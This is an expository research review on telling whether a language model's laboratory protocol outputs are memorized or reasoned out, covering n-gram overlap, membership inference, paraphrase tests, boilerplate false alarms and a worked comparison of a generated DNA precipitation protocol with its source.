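# Detecting memorized protocol text in language model outputs

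## Protocols, memorized text and the four tests

A laboratory protocol is a written set of step-by-step instructions for a procedure, including the reagents, amounts, times and temperatures. Large language models, which are trained on huge collections of text to predict what comes next, can write protocols on request, and researchers use protocol tasks to measure how well a model could support laboratory work. A model may produce a correct answer by working out the procedure from general knowledge of chemistry and biology, by repeating one published protocol from its training data, or, often, by doing some of each.

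Researchers have four main ways to tell whether a model is recalling a source or planning an answer. They measure how much text the answer shares with a published source, check whether the model can finish the source from its opening, examine the probabilities the model gives to the source's words, and reword the task or change its quantities to see whether performance drops. Most work on these methods concerns books, code and exam questions. Protocols are harder to test because much of any protocol is standard practice, which independent authors describe in nearly the same words.

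### What a protocol test asks

In *BioPlanner*, O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023) built an early automatic test of protocol planning, using protocols from protocols.io, a website where scientists post their methods. Each entry has a title, a description and a list of steps. The 100 protocols they kept average 12.5 steps and 641 tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word that a model reads and writes as one unit.

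One of the hundred describes ethanol precipitation, a routine way to concentrate or purify DNA. The user adds salt and ethanol, chills the tube, spins it in a centrifuge, removes the liquid, dries the pellet and dissolves it again. These steps are boilerplate, meaning steps, phrases and quantities that many independently written protocols share. Signed notes from users appear between the steps. Jasu recommends a brief dip in liquid nitrogen for people in a hurry, and Kathleen warns that the pH of water varies. Such notes are distinctive spans, meaning text found only in one source and its copies. A typing error or an unusual quantity can be equally distinctive.

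In the *BioPlanner* test, the model gets a title, a short description and a list of permitted operations, such as adding salt or spinning a tube, and must produce the whole procedure in order. Other tests start from a finished protocol. In *LABBench2* (2026), experts plant an error, such as a changed incubation temperature, and the model must find it. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, ask the model for changes that scientists made when adapting a published protocol to a new experiment. They argue that this takes reasoning about earlier choices and later steps, as well as recalling facts.

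How much a model benefits from remembering the source protocol (the published protocol behind a test item) depends on the test format. Remembering it helps a lot if the model has to write the procedure, because the source protocol is more or less the correct answer. It adds little if the model is given a protocol to adapt.

### How a published protocol can reach the training data

O'Donoghue and colleagues counted over 9,000 public protocols on protocols.io in 2023. By December 2025 there were more than 23,000, according to the owner's press release, *Springer Nature helps streamline researcher workflows and boost open sharing* (2025). In the same release, Springer Nature announced automatic translations of public protocols into five languages. A test that matches English words will miss text copied from these translations.

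Copies also exist outside the site. *ProtoMed-LLM* (2024) describes a collection of about 15,000 public protocols taken from a GitHub mirror, and the *BioPlanner* paper prints the ethanol precipitation protocol in its appendix, including the signed notes. A notice in the protocols.io file *llms.txt* allows AI systems to retrieve public protocols to answer questions but prohibits training on them. The notice can't remove copies that already exist elsewhere. Protocols can also reach training data through general web archives. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose roughly monthly crawls each cover about two billion pages, says that 64% of large language models were trained on its data.

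None of this proves that a given model trained on a given protocol. Developers often keep their training data secret, so we can say only that it may include public protocols.

### Three questions that people run together

Contamination means the presence of a test's items, answers or source texts in a model's training data. It comes in degrees. Xu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, rank it from exposure to material on the same topic or from the same source, through exposure to facts about the test and to test items without answers, up to exposure to items with their answers. But even a firm finding of contamination answers only the first of these questions:

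1. Was the source protocol, or a copy of it, in the training data? If so, it is a member; if not, a non-member.
2. Can the model reproduce its text?
3. Did having trained on it raise the model's score?

Suppose the ethanol precipitation protocol appeared once in a model's training data. Given the first two steps, the model continues with the standard textbook steps of chilling and spinning the tube, but never produces Jasu's tip about liquid nitrogen. It therefore can't reproduce the protocol, even though the protocol is a member of its training set. Now suppose a different model was trained on dozens of copies and can write out the whole page, including the signatures. In the test, every model receives the full protocol and has to adapt it for very short DNA fragments, so being able to reproduce the source doesn't improve this model's score.

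Experiments have found that a model can be trained on a text without being likely to reproduce it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, on books in its training data. They gave the model 50 tokens of a book and computed its chance of producing the next 50 exactly. Passages with at least a 1% chance covered 90.89% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 0.38% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that, for some small models trained from scratch, a test could distinguish texts the models had been trained on from other texts almost perfectly (a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing), although the models could not complete a single training text. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on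 large language models* (2025) points out that even when a test correctly identifies a text as training data, the model is not necessarily especially likely to generate it.

The effect on scores is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing the model with an otherwise identical one that never saw the material. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, trained models for this comparison. They added five copies of two test sets, one of school mathematics problems and one of short programming tasks, to the first 2 billion of 25 billion training tokens. The contaminated models' advantage rose sharply after exposure and then shrank to about nothing. Further training on clean examples of the same tasks brought it back, to more than two percentage points in nearly every case. So a model can have seen a test and show no measurable gain until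 a later stage of training. These models were small, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that the effect grows with the number of repetitions and can fade as training goes on.

Without a clean twin, researchers can only put limits on the effect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes letting four recent models keep writing after they had answered a test question. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out other items from the same tests, including 96.3% of the problems in a well-known programming test, with their reference solutions. None of that text was in the prompt. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, the model's average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55. The model would probably have answered some of those items correctly without having seen them, so the 16.6-point drop is an upper limit on what the detected leaks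 contributed.

A score can also rise without verbatim reproduction. A model may retain the fact that the salt is 3 M sodium acetate but be unable to reproduce the sentence it came from.

### Why recall matters when the score is about danger

Developers use protocol tests to judge whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, includes tests of practical virology knowledge and ProtocolQA, a set of 82 multiple-choice questions made by altering or omitting steps in published protocols. A model that remembers the original protocol can find the altered step by comparison, without understanding why the alteration would ruin the experiment. Its score then overstates how well it would do with an unpublished procedure.

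A risk estimate should still count recalled protocols, because correct steps recalled from a publication work as well as steps the model reasoned out. Recall also saves the user from having to find the right publication, which helps more when the page is hard to find with a search engine. An assessor should lower a score to account for recall when measuring whether a model can plan something new, but not when measuring what it can give a user.

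### Overlap, loss and perplexity

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The overlap between a text x and a reference R, which may be one protocol or a whole corpus, is the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

$$\text{overlap}_n(x, R) = \frac{\text{number of n-grams in } x \text{ that also occur in } R}{\text{number of n-grams in } x}$$

Suppose a model outputs "Add 2.5 volumes of 100% ethanol and mix" and the reference is "Add 2 volumes of 100% ethanol and mix". The output has eight words and therefore six 3-grams. Two contain "2.5" and have no match in the reference, so the overlap is 4/6, or 67%. With 5-grams it is 2/4, or 50%. An output with "25 volumes" would get the same scores, even though that much ethanol would probably overflow the tube. O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that n-gram measures in general can miss small differences that a protocol's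 success depends on, such as the order of actions.

Loss measures how hard a text was for the model to predict. For a text of T tokens it is the average negative log probability that the model gives each token, and perplexity is its exponential:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity}(x) = e^{L(x)}$$

If a model gives every token in a passage a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30 and the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. At 0.9 per token, the loss is 0.105 and the perplexity is 1.11. Although such text is easy to predict, the chance of producing a 50-token passage word for word is only 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about 0.5%.

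### The four tests and the access they need

The text overlap test applies the formula above to a model's output and a suspected source, and needs only those two texts. To look for sources that nobody suspects, the tester needs the training data or a good substitute.

A prefix-completion probe gives the model the start of a text and checks whether it produces the rest. The basic version needs only the model's outputs. Cooper and colleagues used a finer version that computes the probability of the exact continuation, which requires token probabilities. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1%. The method works better on models that continue a text than on chatbots, which tend to reply to it.

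Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest form flags every text whose loss falls below a cutoff. This requires token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) presents a method that uses n-grams in the model's outputs instead.

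Paraphrase sensitivity is how much a model's score or loss worsens when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. A worse result suggests that the model relied on the original wording, unless the new wording is harder to follow. Comparing scores requires only the model's outputs, but comparing losses requires token probabilities. A related check changes a quantity in the text so that the remembered answer becomes wrong.

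### Boilerplate and false alarms

Each test gives evidence of memorization only so far as it flags members more often than non-members. In terms of odds:

$$\text{odds of membership after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{member})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{non-member})}$$

The denominator is the test's false positive rate, which testers estimate on comparison protocols that they know were not in the training data. Suppose, for illustration, that a test flags 90% of members and that a protocol has a 50% chance of being a member. A flag raises that probability to only 60% if the test also flags 60% of non-members, but to about 95% if it flags 5% of them.

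For novels, the denominator can be tiny. Cooper and colleagues ran their probe on a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training had ended. Apart from popular quotes and the copyright notice, no passage reached even a trillionth of their 0.1% threshold. The copyright notice is boilerplate, which takes up a page in a novel but runs through the instructions themselves in a protocol. This is partly because research groups keep their own versions of protocols, each adapted from a canonical source, as *An Annotated Corpus for Machine Reading of Instructions in Wet Lab Protocols* (2018) notes. Two laboratories that have never been in contact may therefore both be editing the same source.

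Rules of thumb from other kinds of text may not apply to protocols. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) treats about 50 tokens, or 37 words, as the shortest match that supports a claim of memorization, since shorter matches may be common phrases or text that the prompt revealed. The average step in the *BioPlanner* collection is 52.6 tokens long, so a single standard step could meet this threshold, although how often two authors use identical wording over that length needs to be measured.

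Better models make the problem worse. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that capable models generate short stretches of comparable text that was not in their training data at very high rates. In *How much do language models memorize?*, models trained on a large enough dataset without duplicates completed texts from that dataset no more often than texts they had never seen.

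Distinctive spans, where a protocol has any, help distinguish memorization from competence. In one of the programming problems that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out, the word "example" appears as "examble", exactly as in the original, and programming skill would not lead a model to that misspelling. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to token probabilities. Tokens that a model predicts correctly are weak evidence of membership, because a comparable model that never saw the text usually gets them right too. The useful evidence comes from tokens that the model gets wrong but still rates as more likely than the comparison model does. Any competent model will expect ethanol after "100%" in a precipitation protocol, but it would not expect Jasu's liquid nitrogen. If a protocol has no such oddity, all four tests have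 little evidence to use.

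## How much text unrelated protocols share

Before treating a match between a model's output and a published protocol as a sign of memorization, a tester needs to know how closely two protocols match when neither author copied the other. The best measurements come from research papers rather than protocols. They show that short phrases recur throughout biomedical writing, while long matching passages are rare and appear most often in methods sections.

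### Where the shared text comes from

Laboratories that buy the same DNA purification kit receive the same manual. Their written protocols tend to follow it closely, since the manufacturer designed the buffers to work in the order and amounts the manual specifies. A model that writes these steps may have learned them from the manual or from any page that repeats them.

Authors have even less choice in how they describe standard buffers and reaction mixes. Many ethanol precipitation protocols end by dissolving the DNA in TE buffer, which is 10 mM Tris and 1 mM EDTA, usually at pH 8.0. An author who listed very different concentrations would be describing a different buffer.

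Protocols describe routine actions such as spinning, washing and incubating in fixed phrases. "Centrifuge at 12,000 g for 10 min at 4 °C" gives a speed, a time and a temperature because the reader needs all three, and most authors put them in that order. *Text-Based Plagiarism in Scientific Publishing* quotes Catriona Fennell, a director at the publisher Elsevier, as saying that there are "only so many different ways" to describe running a gel, which laboratories use to separate DNA fragments by size.

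Some shared text does come from one author. Repository users take someone's protocol, change a few steps to suit their own samples and upload the result as a new entry. Authors also reuse their own methods text across papers, which journal guidance often permits. *Text recycling: acceptable or misconduct?*, which discusses guidelines for editors, argues that repeating a method's description word for word, with a citation, shows readers that the method was the same. *Text recycling: defining the boundaries of acceptable reuse of one's own work* also accepts limited reuse for standard techniques, but reports that authors submitting to the journal *Conservation Physiology* commonly reuse substantial parts of their methods sections.

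A match on a kit step, a buffer recipe or a centrifuge setting is almost no evidence about which page a model was trained on. Matching text from an edited copy or a reused methods section is better evidence because the wording has a single origin, but the model may have been trained on a different version of that text. A source protocol can be absent from the training data even when other pages in the data contain nearly all of its text.

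### Seven-word phrases in biomedical papers

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, counted shared phrases in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public text collection from 2020 used to train several open models. Its makers held some documents back from training. For these non-members, the researchers computed the share of 7-grams (runs of seven words) that occur anywhere in the training data.

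| Type of text | Average share of 7-grams found in the training data |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.5% |
| arXiv preprints | 39.3% |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 41.0% |
| Legal texts (FreeLaw) | 62.3% |
| Mathematics exercises (DM Mathematics) | 72.8% |
| Computer code (GitHub) | 76.9% |

The 41.0% for biomedical papers probably describes only their openings, because Duan and colleagues cut each test document to its first 200 words. The start of a research paper contains hardly any methods text. A 200-word sample has 194 7-grams, so on average about 80 of them also occurred in the training data, possibly scattered over many documents. A non-member could even reach 100% this way, according to a footnote in the paper, though this becomes less likely for longer n-grams.

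The figure is therefore a background level for comparisons with a whole corpus. It is unremarkable for 45% of the 7-grams in a biomedical output to appear somewhere in the training set. If 45% appeared in a single protocol, the tester would have to look for an explanation, such as a common kit manual, a copied page or a memorized source.

Methods text may have a higher background level of overlap than openings do. Duan and colleagues think code overlaps so much because it repeats material such as copyright notices, function definitions and web page tags, and protocols similarly repeat standard steps. Newer training sets are also far larger than the Pile, so any phrase has more chances to appear. But protocols are full of numbers, and changing only the speed in the centrifuge instruction above would leave just one of its four 7-grams intact. Until someone runs the same count on protocols,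 41% is a rough guide at best.

Texts written after the Pile was complete shared much less with it. Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards had an average overlap of 13.9%. Preprints from August 2020, only weeks after the Pile's preprints end, had 22.7%, and those from June 2023 had 20.5%. Scientific language can't have changed enough in a few weeks to explain most of the drop from 39.3%. Duan and colleagues followed the Pile's conversion steps but downloaded the later preprints by a different method, so an unnoticed difference in processing may have caused the drop.

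The same thing could happen with protocols. Newly published protocols are the obvious ones to compare against, because a model can't have been trained on them. But if the tester gets them in a different format from older pages, or if they describe newer techniques, they will share fewer phrases with the training data than older protocols that the model wasn't trained on. The test's false positive rate will then look lower than it is.

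### Reused methods sections

Studies of plagiarism and text reuse give a better idea of how much two particular texts share. In *Systematic Characterizations of Text Similarity in Full Text Biomedical Publications*, Sun, Errami and colleagues (2010) compared 72,011 papers from PubMed Central section by section, using a program that scores text similarity. They called two sections similar if their score was at least half of what a section gets when compared with itself. Among 50,360 methods sections they found 935 similar pairs, or about 19 per thousand sections. The rate was 5.2 per thousand for introductions and 3.2 for results. The rates in the paper's abstract are somewhat different, but the three sections rank in the same order.

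In 330 of the 935 pairs, the two papers had no author in common. Some of these authors may have copied from each other, and others may have followed the same manual or older paper. The program can't distinguish these cases.

The 50,360 sections form more than a billion possible pairs, so fewer than one pair in a million was similar. That rate is the wrong baseline for a tester judging whether a close resemblance is evidence of copying, because most random pairs of papers describe different experiments. A tester compares one DNA precipitation protocol with another, and two accounts of the same procedure must resemble each other far more often.

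Sun, Errami and colleagues also looked at 193 pairs of papers known to be duplicates. Results sections were similar in 94% of these pairs and methods sections in 89%. Since unrelated papers seldom have similar results sections, a match there is a better sign of duplication than a match in the methods. A protocol is almost entirely methods text, so it usually lacks the results text in which a match would be most informative.

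In *Text recycling in STEM*, Anson and Moskovitz (2020) measured text reuse within research groups. They collected five papers from each of 80 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation and compared every sentence with every sentence in the group's other papers. To catch light rewording, their program counted matching words in a different order and words that differed by one letter, as well as unbroken runs of matching words. The average paper contained about 3 to 5.5 recycled sentences out of roughly 250, depending on the field. About a fifth of the papers contained none, while one engineering group recycled around 50 sentences per paper, or about 20% of the text. This is twice the share that *Text recycling in health sciences research literature* suggests journals might allow in introductions and methods sections.

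Anson and Moskovitz counted a reused sentence as verbatim if one unbroken match covered at least 80% of it. In every field, altered sentences outnumbered verbatim ones, which averaged one or two per paper. A test for long exact matches alone would therefore miss most of the reuse, even between papers from the same group.

These counts cover whole papers, and the share in methods sections alone is probably higher. Roig (2005), as summarized by Anson and Moskovitz, compared nine psychology articles with earlier work by the same authors. Five pairs of papers shared many six-word strings, nearly all in the methods sections.

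Estimates of reuse also depend heavily on how a study counts n-grams. According to Anson and Moskovitz, Citron and Ginsparg (2015) searched almost 800,000 preprints and found that about 100,000 shared more than 100 7-grams with other work by the same authors. Anson and Moskovitz take this to mean that one preprint in eight contained more than 10% recycled text, assuming an average length of 7,000 words. That holds only if the matching 7-grams don't overlap. A single copied passage of 106 words contains 100 overlapping 7-grams but makes up only 1.5% of a 7,000-word paper. Reports of n-gram overlap for a protocol should therefore include the length of the matching passages.

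Even a program built to avoid false alarms produced some. Anson and Moskovitz tuned the program on sentences that people had labelled, and about 93% of what it flagged in a final check was real reuse. One error was a pair of sentences about different chemicals. Both contain the eight words "were purchased from Sigma Aldrich St Louis MO", which alone produce two matching 7-grams, and both go on to describe preparing stock solutions. Another pair shares a long statement about the care of laboratory animals, and institutions encourage researchers to use that exact wording. Anson and Moskovitz consider such false alarms nearly unavoidable when a computer does the matching.

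In *An observational analysis of the trope “A p-value of < 0.05”*, White, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2022) analysed the statistical methods sections of 111,731 papers in *PLOS ONE*. A third of the papers contained at least one sentence that exactly matched a sentence in another paper, and 11% contained a close match for one stock sentence defining statistical significance as a p-value below 0.05. Only 0.47% had copied a whole section. A matching sentence is therefore weak evidence of copying in this kind of text, while a matching section is much stronger evidence.

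The same study shows that papers can report the same fact in different words. A search for GraphPad Prism, a statistics program, found 6,844 papers, but only 263 closely matched the stock sentence "statistical analysis was performed using GraphPad Prism". Others added a version number or the city where the company is based. A test that matches on shared details, such as software, reagents or temperatures, will therefore have a much higher false positive rate than one that matches whole sentences, so the rate measured for sentences can't be used for details.

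### Near-duplicates in protocol datasets

When researchers build datasets from public protocols, one version of a protocol can end up in the training data and a slightly edited version in the test set. A model can then score well by remembering the version it was trained on.

In *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built SciRecipe, a dataset for training and testing models on protocol writing. They collected over 23,000 protocols from Nature Protocols, Bio-protocol and protocols.io, and found that many were slightly modified versions of the same experiment. To remove them, they used a language model to turn each title into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and linked any two protocols whose lists were similar enough. They treated protocols connected by a chain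 of links as one group, then thinned out each group.

Cleaning removed about half of the protocols and left about 12,000. Duplicates were only some of those removed, because the researchers also dropped protocols that were too long, incomplete or full of figures.

Comparing titles is quick, but it misses protocols that have the same steps but different titles. "Concentrating DNA before sequencing" and "Ethanol precipitation of PCR products" could describe the same procedure in the same words. Two protocols called "DNA extraction" would match, though they may have little in common if one starts from leaves and the other from blood. Chains of links add to this problem because they can group the first and last protocols in a chain even if their titles are not very similar.

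Sun, Jiang and colleagues used Grok-4, a model from xAI, to summarize and restructure the SciRecipe protocols whose layout was too irregular for simple rules, so the dataset no longer has the published wording of those protocols. A tester who compares a model's output with the SciRecipe version could find little overlap even if the model had reproduced the original page word for word.

In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) handled duplicates differently. LabCompiler is a system that repairs faulty protocols and converts them into instructions for laboratory machines and people. To test the repairs, they took protocols from SciRecipe and planted one error in each copy, for example by deleting a step. They made 2,400 faulty protocols and split them into a training set of 400 and a test set of 2,000. One source protocol could supply several items, each with a different type of error,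 but these all went into the same set so that the system couldn't learn the correct text in training and use it to repair a test item.

This rule is based on the source protocol's ID number, so it doesn't catch entries with nearly the same text but different numbers. Thinning out similar titles in SciRecipe should have removed some of these near-duplicates, but not those with dissimilar titles. If the split was otherwise random and a test protocol had one such near-duplicate in the data, there was about a one in six chance that it was in the learning part.

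Another result suggests that this leak did little harm. Li and colleagues also tested LabCompiler on 259 protocols with natural errors, written by teams in the iGEM synthetic biology competition, and used none of these for learning. Learning from the 400 examples raised the system's accuracy at identifying the type of error from 66.9% to 77.6% on the planted errors, and from 54.4% to 76.8% on the iGEM protocols. If near-duplicates had produced most of the gain, it should have been smaller on the iGEM protocols, but it was about twice as large. The two sets differ in other ways too, so the comparison isn't decisive.

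A more thorough check would compare the steps themselves, but boilerplate gets in the way there too. Two protocols that use the same kit on different samples would look like duplicates, and a strict cutoff would remove one even though the two pose different problems. No check within a dataset can show whether the language model being tested was trained on the original pages.

### Conventional and unconventional quantities

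A matching number can be much stronger or much weaker evidence of memorization than a matching phrase. Plain n-gram overlap doesn't reflect this difference unless the tester gives rare n-grams more weight. Many quantities in protocols have one conventional value. Laboratories incubate many bacteria and enzymes at 37 °C and keep samples cold at 4 °C, and a common wash for DNA pellets is 70% ethanol. If an output and its suspected source share these values, the match may only reflect standard practice.

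Suppose that a model that has memorized the source always gives the source's value, and let q be the chance that it would give this value without having memorized the source. By the odds formula from the previous section, agreement then multiplies the odds of memorization by 1/q. If q is 0.8, as it might be for a conventional value, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.25, which raises a 50% probability of memorization to about 56%. If q is 0.01, the odds rise by a factor of 100, which raises the same 50% to about 99%.

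Some of the planted errors in LabCompiler replace values with a high q. For example, one changes an incubation temperature from 37 °C to 4 °C. A model that changes it back may have memorized the source protocol, but it may equally well have learned the usual temperature for that reaction. If the source had used 31 °C for no stated reason, and the model restored that exact value, recall would be the better explanation.

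The share of published protocols that use a value gives a first estimate of q, but it can be too low. If 60% of authors choose a certain volume, a model set to give its most likely answer may choose it almost every time, which would put q close to 1. A tester can estimate q more directly by asking the model for the same procedure many times without mentioning the source, but a model that has memorized the source may still give the source's value. Using another model that is known not to have seen the source avoids this problem.

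Several matching numbers can be weak evidence if they share a source. Suppose that an output and a source agree on five quantities, each with a q of 0.5. If authors chose the five independently, agreement on all of them would multiply the odds by 32. But if all five come from the same kit manual, a model that follows the manual reproduces them together, and the factor is only 2. The tester should therefore count the manual once, not once for each number.

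An unusual number may also come from a standard rule. For example, a protocol that starts with 175 µL of DNA solution and adds the conventional 2.5 volumes of ethanol uses 437.5 µL of ethanol. If the prompt gives the starting volume, a model can calculate that amount. The number is distinctive only if it can't be worked out from the prompt and standard practice.

Even an odd value may not identify a single source, because people who adapt a protocol for a new sample often leave most of its quantities unchanged. An odd incubation time can therefore spread to many protocols, along with the standard steps around it. A model that outputs that time has probably learned from one or more of these protocols, but not necessarily from the suspected source. Before counting a value as a distinctive span, the tester should search for it in other protocols for the same procedure.

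## Comparing a generated DNA precipitation protocol with its source

The appendix of *BioPlanner* contains both the ethanol precipitation protocol and a model's attempt to reconstruct it, so readers can compare the two. O'Donoghue and colleagues don't say which model made the attempt. Their main experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now outdated. They did not test whether either model had memorized the protocol.

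### What the model filled in

The model wrote pseudocode, a list of commands in the style of a computer program. It could use only eight functions, such as `add_salt` and `spin_tube`, each with named slots (arguments) to fill in.

The function names reveal the steps. The order in which they are listed can also reveal the order of the steps, because the list roughly followed the source unless the researchers shuffled it. Shuffling cut GPT-4's accuracy at choosing the next step from 70.6% to 57.0%. Agreement on the steps is therefore not evidence of recall, and only the function arguments are worth comparing.

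| Step | Source protocol | Model's version |
|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1/10 volume of 3 M sodium acetate, or 1/2 volume of 5 M ammonium acetate | 1/10 volume of 0.3 M sodium acetate or 0.2 M sodium chloride |
| Ethanol | 2–3 volumes | 2.5 volumes |
| Freezing | −20 °C overnight | −20 °C, 30 minutes to overnight |
| Spin | Full speed, 4 °C, 30 minutes | 12,000 × g, 4 °C, 20 minutes |
| Wash | None | 1 volume of ethanol, then 5 minutes at 12,000 × g and 4 °C |
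| Drying | In air for 15 minutes, or under vacuum | In air or under vacuum, about 5 minutes |
| Dissolving | Water, though a note recommends TE buffer | Water or TE buffer |

The generated protocol and its source both use a tenth volume of salt, freeze at −20 °C and spin at 4 °C. Boston Children's Hospital's *Ethanol precipitation of RNA/DNA* gives the same three values, so the match barely raises the odds that the model memorized the source. The model's 2.5 volumes of ethanol are also common. iGEM's *Ethanol Precipitation*, a page from the 2010 student competition, uses that figure, and the worked example in Barrick Lab's *Ethanol Precipitation* uses the same ratio (150 µl of ethanol for 60 µl of DNA).

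Where the generated protocol differs from its source, it still mostly follows standard practice. *Purification of nucleic acids* (2023) also specifies centrifugation at 12,000 × g and 4 °C. The generated protocol includes an ethanol wash that the source lacks, but the hospital and Barrick Lab protocols both include one.

The most telling difference is the salt concentration. Adding a tenth volume of 3 M sodium acetate brings the mixture to roughly 0.3 M, but the model gave 0.3 M as the concentration of the stock solution, which would leave the mixture with about a tenth of the intended salt. A model copying the source would have written 3 M. The model seems to have substituted the final concentration for the stock concentration.

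The comparison doesn't rule out that the model had memorized the protocol. Pseudocode has no place for Jasu's liquid nitrogen tip or Kathleen's warning about water, so the output would omit them even if the model had memorized them.

Scores against the paper's reference answer are also hard to interpret. GPT-4 wrote that reference from the source, changing "2-3 volumes" to 2, and a scientist checked it. The model's 2.5 therefore fits the source but not the reference. The paper measures order by counting the steps one would have to insert, delete or replace to match the reference, then dividing by the number of steps in the reference. The wash adds four steps to a reference of eight, which gives an error of 0.5, although many biologists would consider the wash an improvement.

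### Counting shared words in one sentence

Overlap is easier to see in ordinary prose. The source's spin step reads "Spin at full speed in a standard microcentrifuge at 4 degrees for 30 minutes". For comparison, this sentence is invented, not model output: "Spin at full speed in a microcentrifuge at 4 degrees for 20 minutes". It drops "standard" and changes the time, and any biologist might have written it.

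The longest shared run is six words, "Spin at full speed in a". N-gram coverage, the overlap formula from the first section, depends on n-gram length and on how the tester treats numbers. The last column below shows coverage after replacing every number with the same placeholder.

| Run length | Shared runs, exact numbers | Shared runs, numbers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 12 of 13 (92%) | 13 of 13 (100%) |
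| 3 words | 7 of 11 (64%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| 5 words | 3 of 9 (33%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| 7 words | 0 of 7 (0%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |

A tester who flags anything above 50% would flag this sentence when comparing three-word runs, but not five-word runs. With the numbers replaced, the tester would flag it at five words too. A change near the end of a sentence also breaks fewer runs than one in the middle. If the sentence had kept "standard" and changed only the time, 8 of its 10 five-word runs would match.

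Replacing numbers with a placeholder helps to find copies that someone has adapted to a new sample. But it also makes a 5-minute spin identical to a 30-minute one, and makes unrelated centrifuge steps look more similar. It's better to count matching words with the numbers replaced, then compare the numbers separately, giving little weight to matches between conventional values.

The iGEM page has the source's spin sentence word for word, so all ten of its five-word runs match. The instruction in the hospital's version is to centrifuge "at full speed (13000rpm)" at 4 °C for 30 minutes. The speed setting, temperature and time match the source, but the sentence shares no five-word run with it. The invented sentence has the wrong time but still scores higher than the hospital's real one.

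### BLEU and ROUGE-L

Two other common measures give the same pair of sentences much higher scores. BLEU, which researchers developed to grade machine translation, combines the shares of matching 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-grams:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad B = \min\left(1, e^{1 - r/c}\right)$$

The terms p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the output's n-grams that match the reference, r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. The factor B lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference, which could otherwise score well with only a few matching words. For the invented sentence, the four shares are 12/13, 9/12, 7/11 and 5/10, and their geometric mean is 0.685. The output has 13 words and the reference has 14, so B is 0.926 and BLEU is 0.63.

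ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that sequence has 12 words, every word in the invented sentence except "20". It covers 86% of the source sentence and 92% of the invented one, and the harmonic mean of the two (F1) is 89%.

*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes several ways to turn such measures into a yes-or-no decision, each with a cutoff chosen in advance. One divides the length of the longest shared run by the length of the shorter text. In words, this ratio is 6/13, or 46%. With a 50% cutoff, the sentence would be flagged under BLEU and ROUGE-L but not under this measure or five-word coverage. Because the result depends on the measure, the run length and the cutoff, a report of "high overlap" is hard to interpret without them.

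ROUGE-L needs particular care with protocols. It ignores gaps between matching words, so two descriptions of the same procedure can have many matches just because both mention salt, ethanol, freezing and spinning in that order. Exact match fails if a single token differs. *Hubble* (2025) uses both metrics on 100-token continuations of a passage. Comparing the two scores would be informative for protocols, since a copied passage with one changed incubation time would fail exact match but still get a very high ROUGE-L score.

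### What a low BLEU score rules out

BioProBench, a 2025 set of protocol tasks, uses BLEU to compare whole generated protocols with the published ones. The highest score was 10.23%. A model that routinely reproduced the published text would have scored close to 100%, so the models did not usually copy whole protocols, though they may have copied some protocols or passages.

A low average score does not rule out a few copied protocols. If a model reproduced 5 protocols in every 100 word for word and averaged 5.5% on the rest, its mean BLEU would be 10.2%. Copying part of a protocol can also produce a low score. If a model wrote the first 30% of the reference perfectly and then stopped, every n-gram in its output would match, but the length factor would reduce its BLEU to 9.7%. Inserting one memorized note into an otherwise original protocol would hardly change the score.

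BLEU also compares the output with only one version of the text. A model could score low against the official reference if it had memorized a reworded copy on another site, or if it had memorized every quantity but expressed it differently, as the hospital's spin step does.

For the same reason, a low score doesn't show that a protocol is wrong. In *BioPlanner*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored only 0.10 to 0.12 out of 1 on the arguments of whole protocols. Many of those arguments are very short, such as "-20" or "overnight". Plain BLEU gives zero to any answer under four words, even a perfect one, because it has no 4-grams to match. Software usually corrects for this, and the choice of correction can change the score.

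Testing for memorization with BLEU would require comparing each of the highest-scoring outputs with other protocols for the same procedure. An average score over the whole test set can't show whether a particular output was memorized.

### Giving rare phrases more weight

The source contains the phrase "dip you epi", where Jasu meant "your" and shortened the brand name of the tube. Plain coverage counts this as one three-word run, worth exactly as much as "at 4 degrees". A tester can correct this by weighting each n-gram g according to how few protocols contain it:

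$$w(g) = \ln\frac{N}{d(g)}, \qquad \text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_{g \in S \cap x} w(g)}{\sum_{g \in S} w(g)}$$

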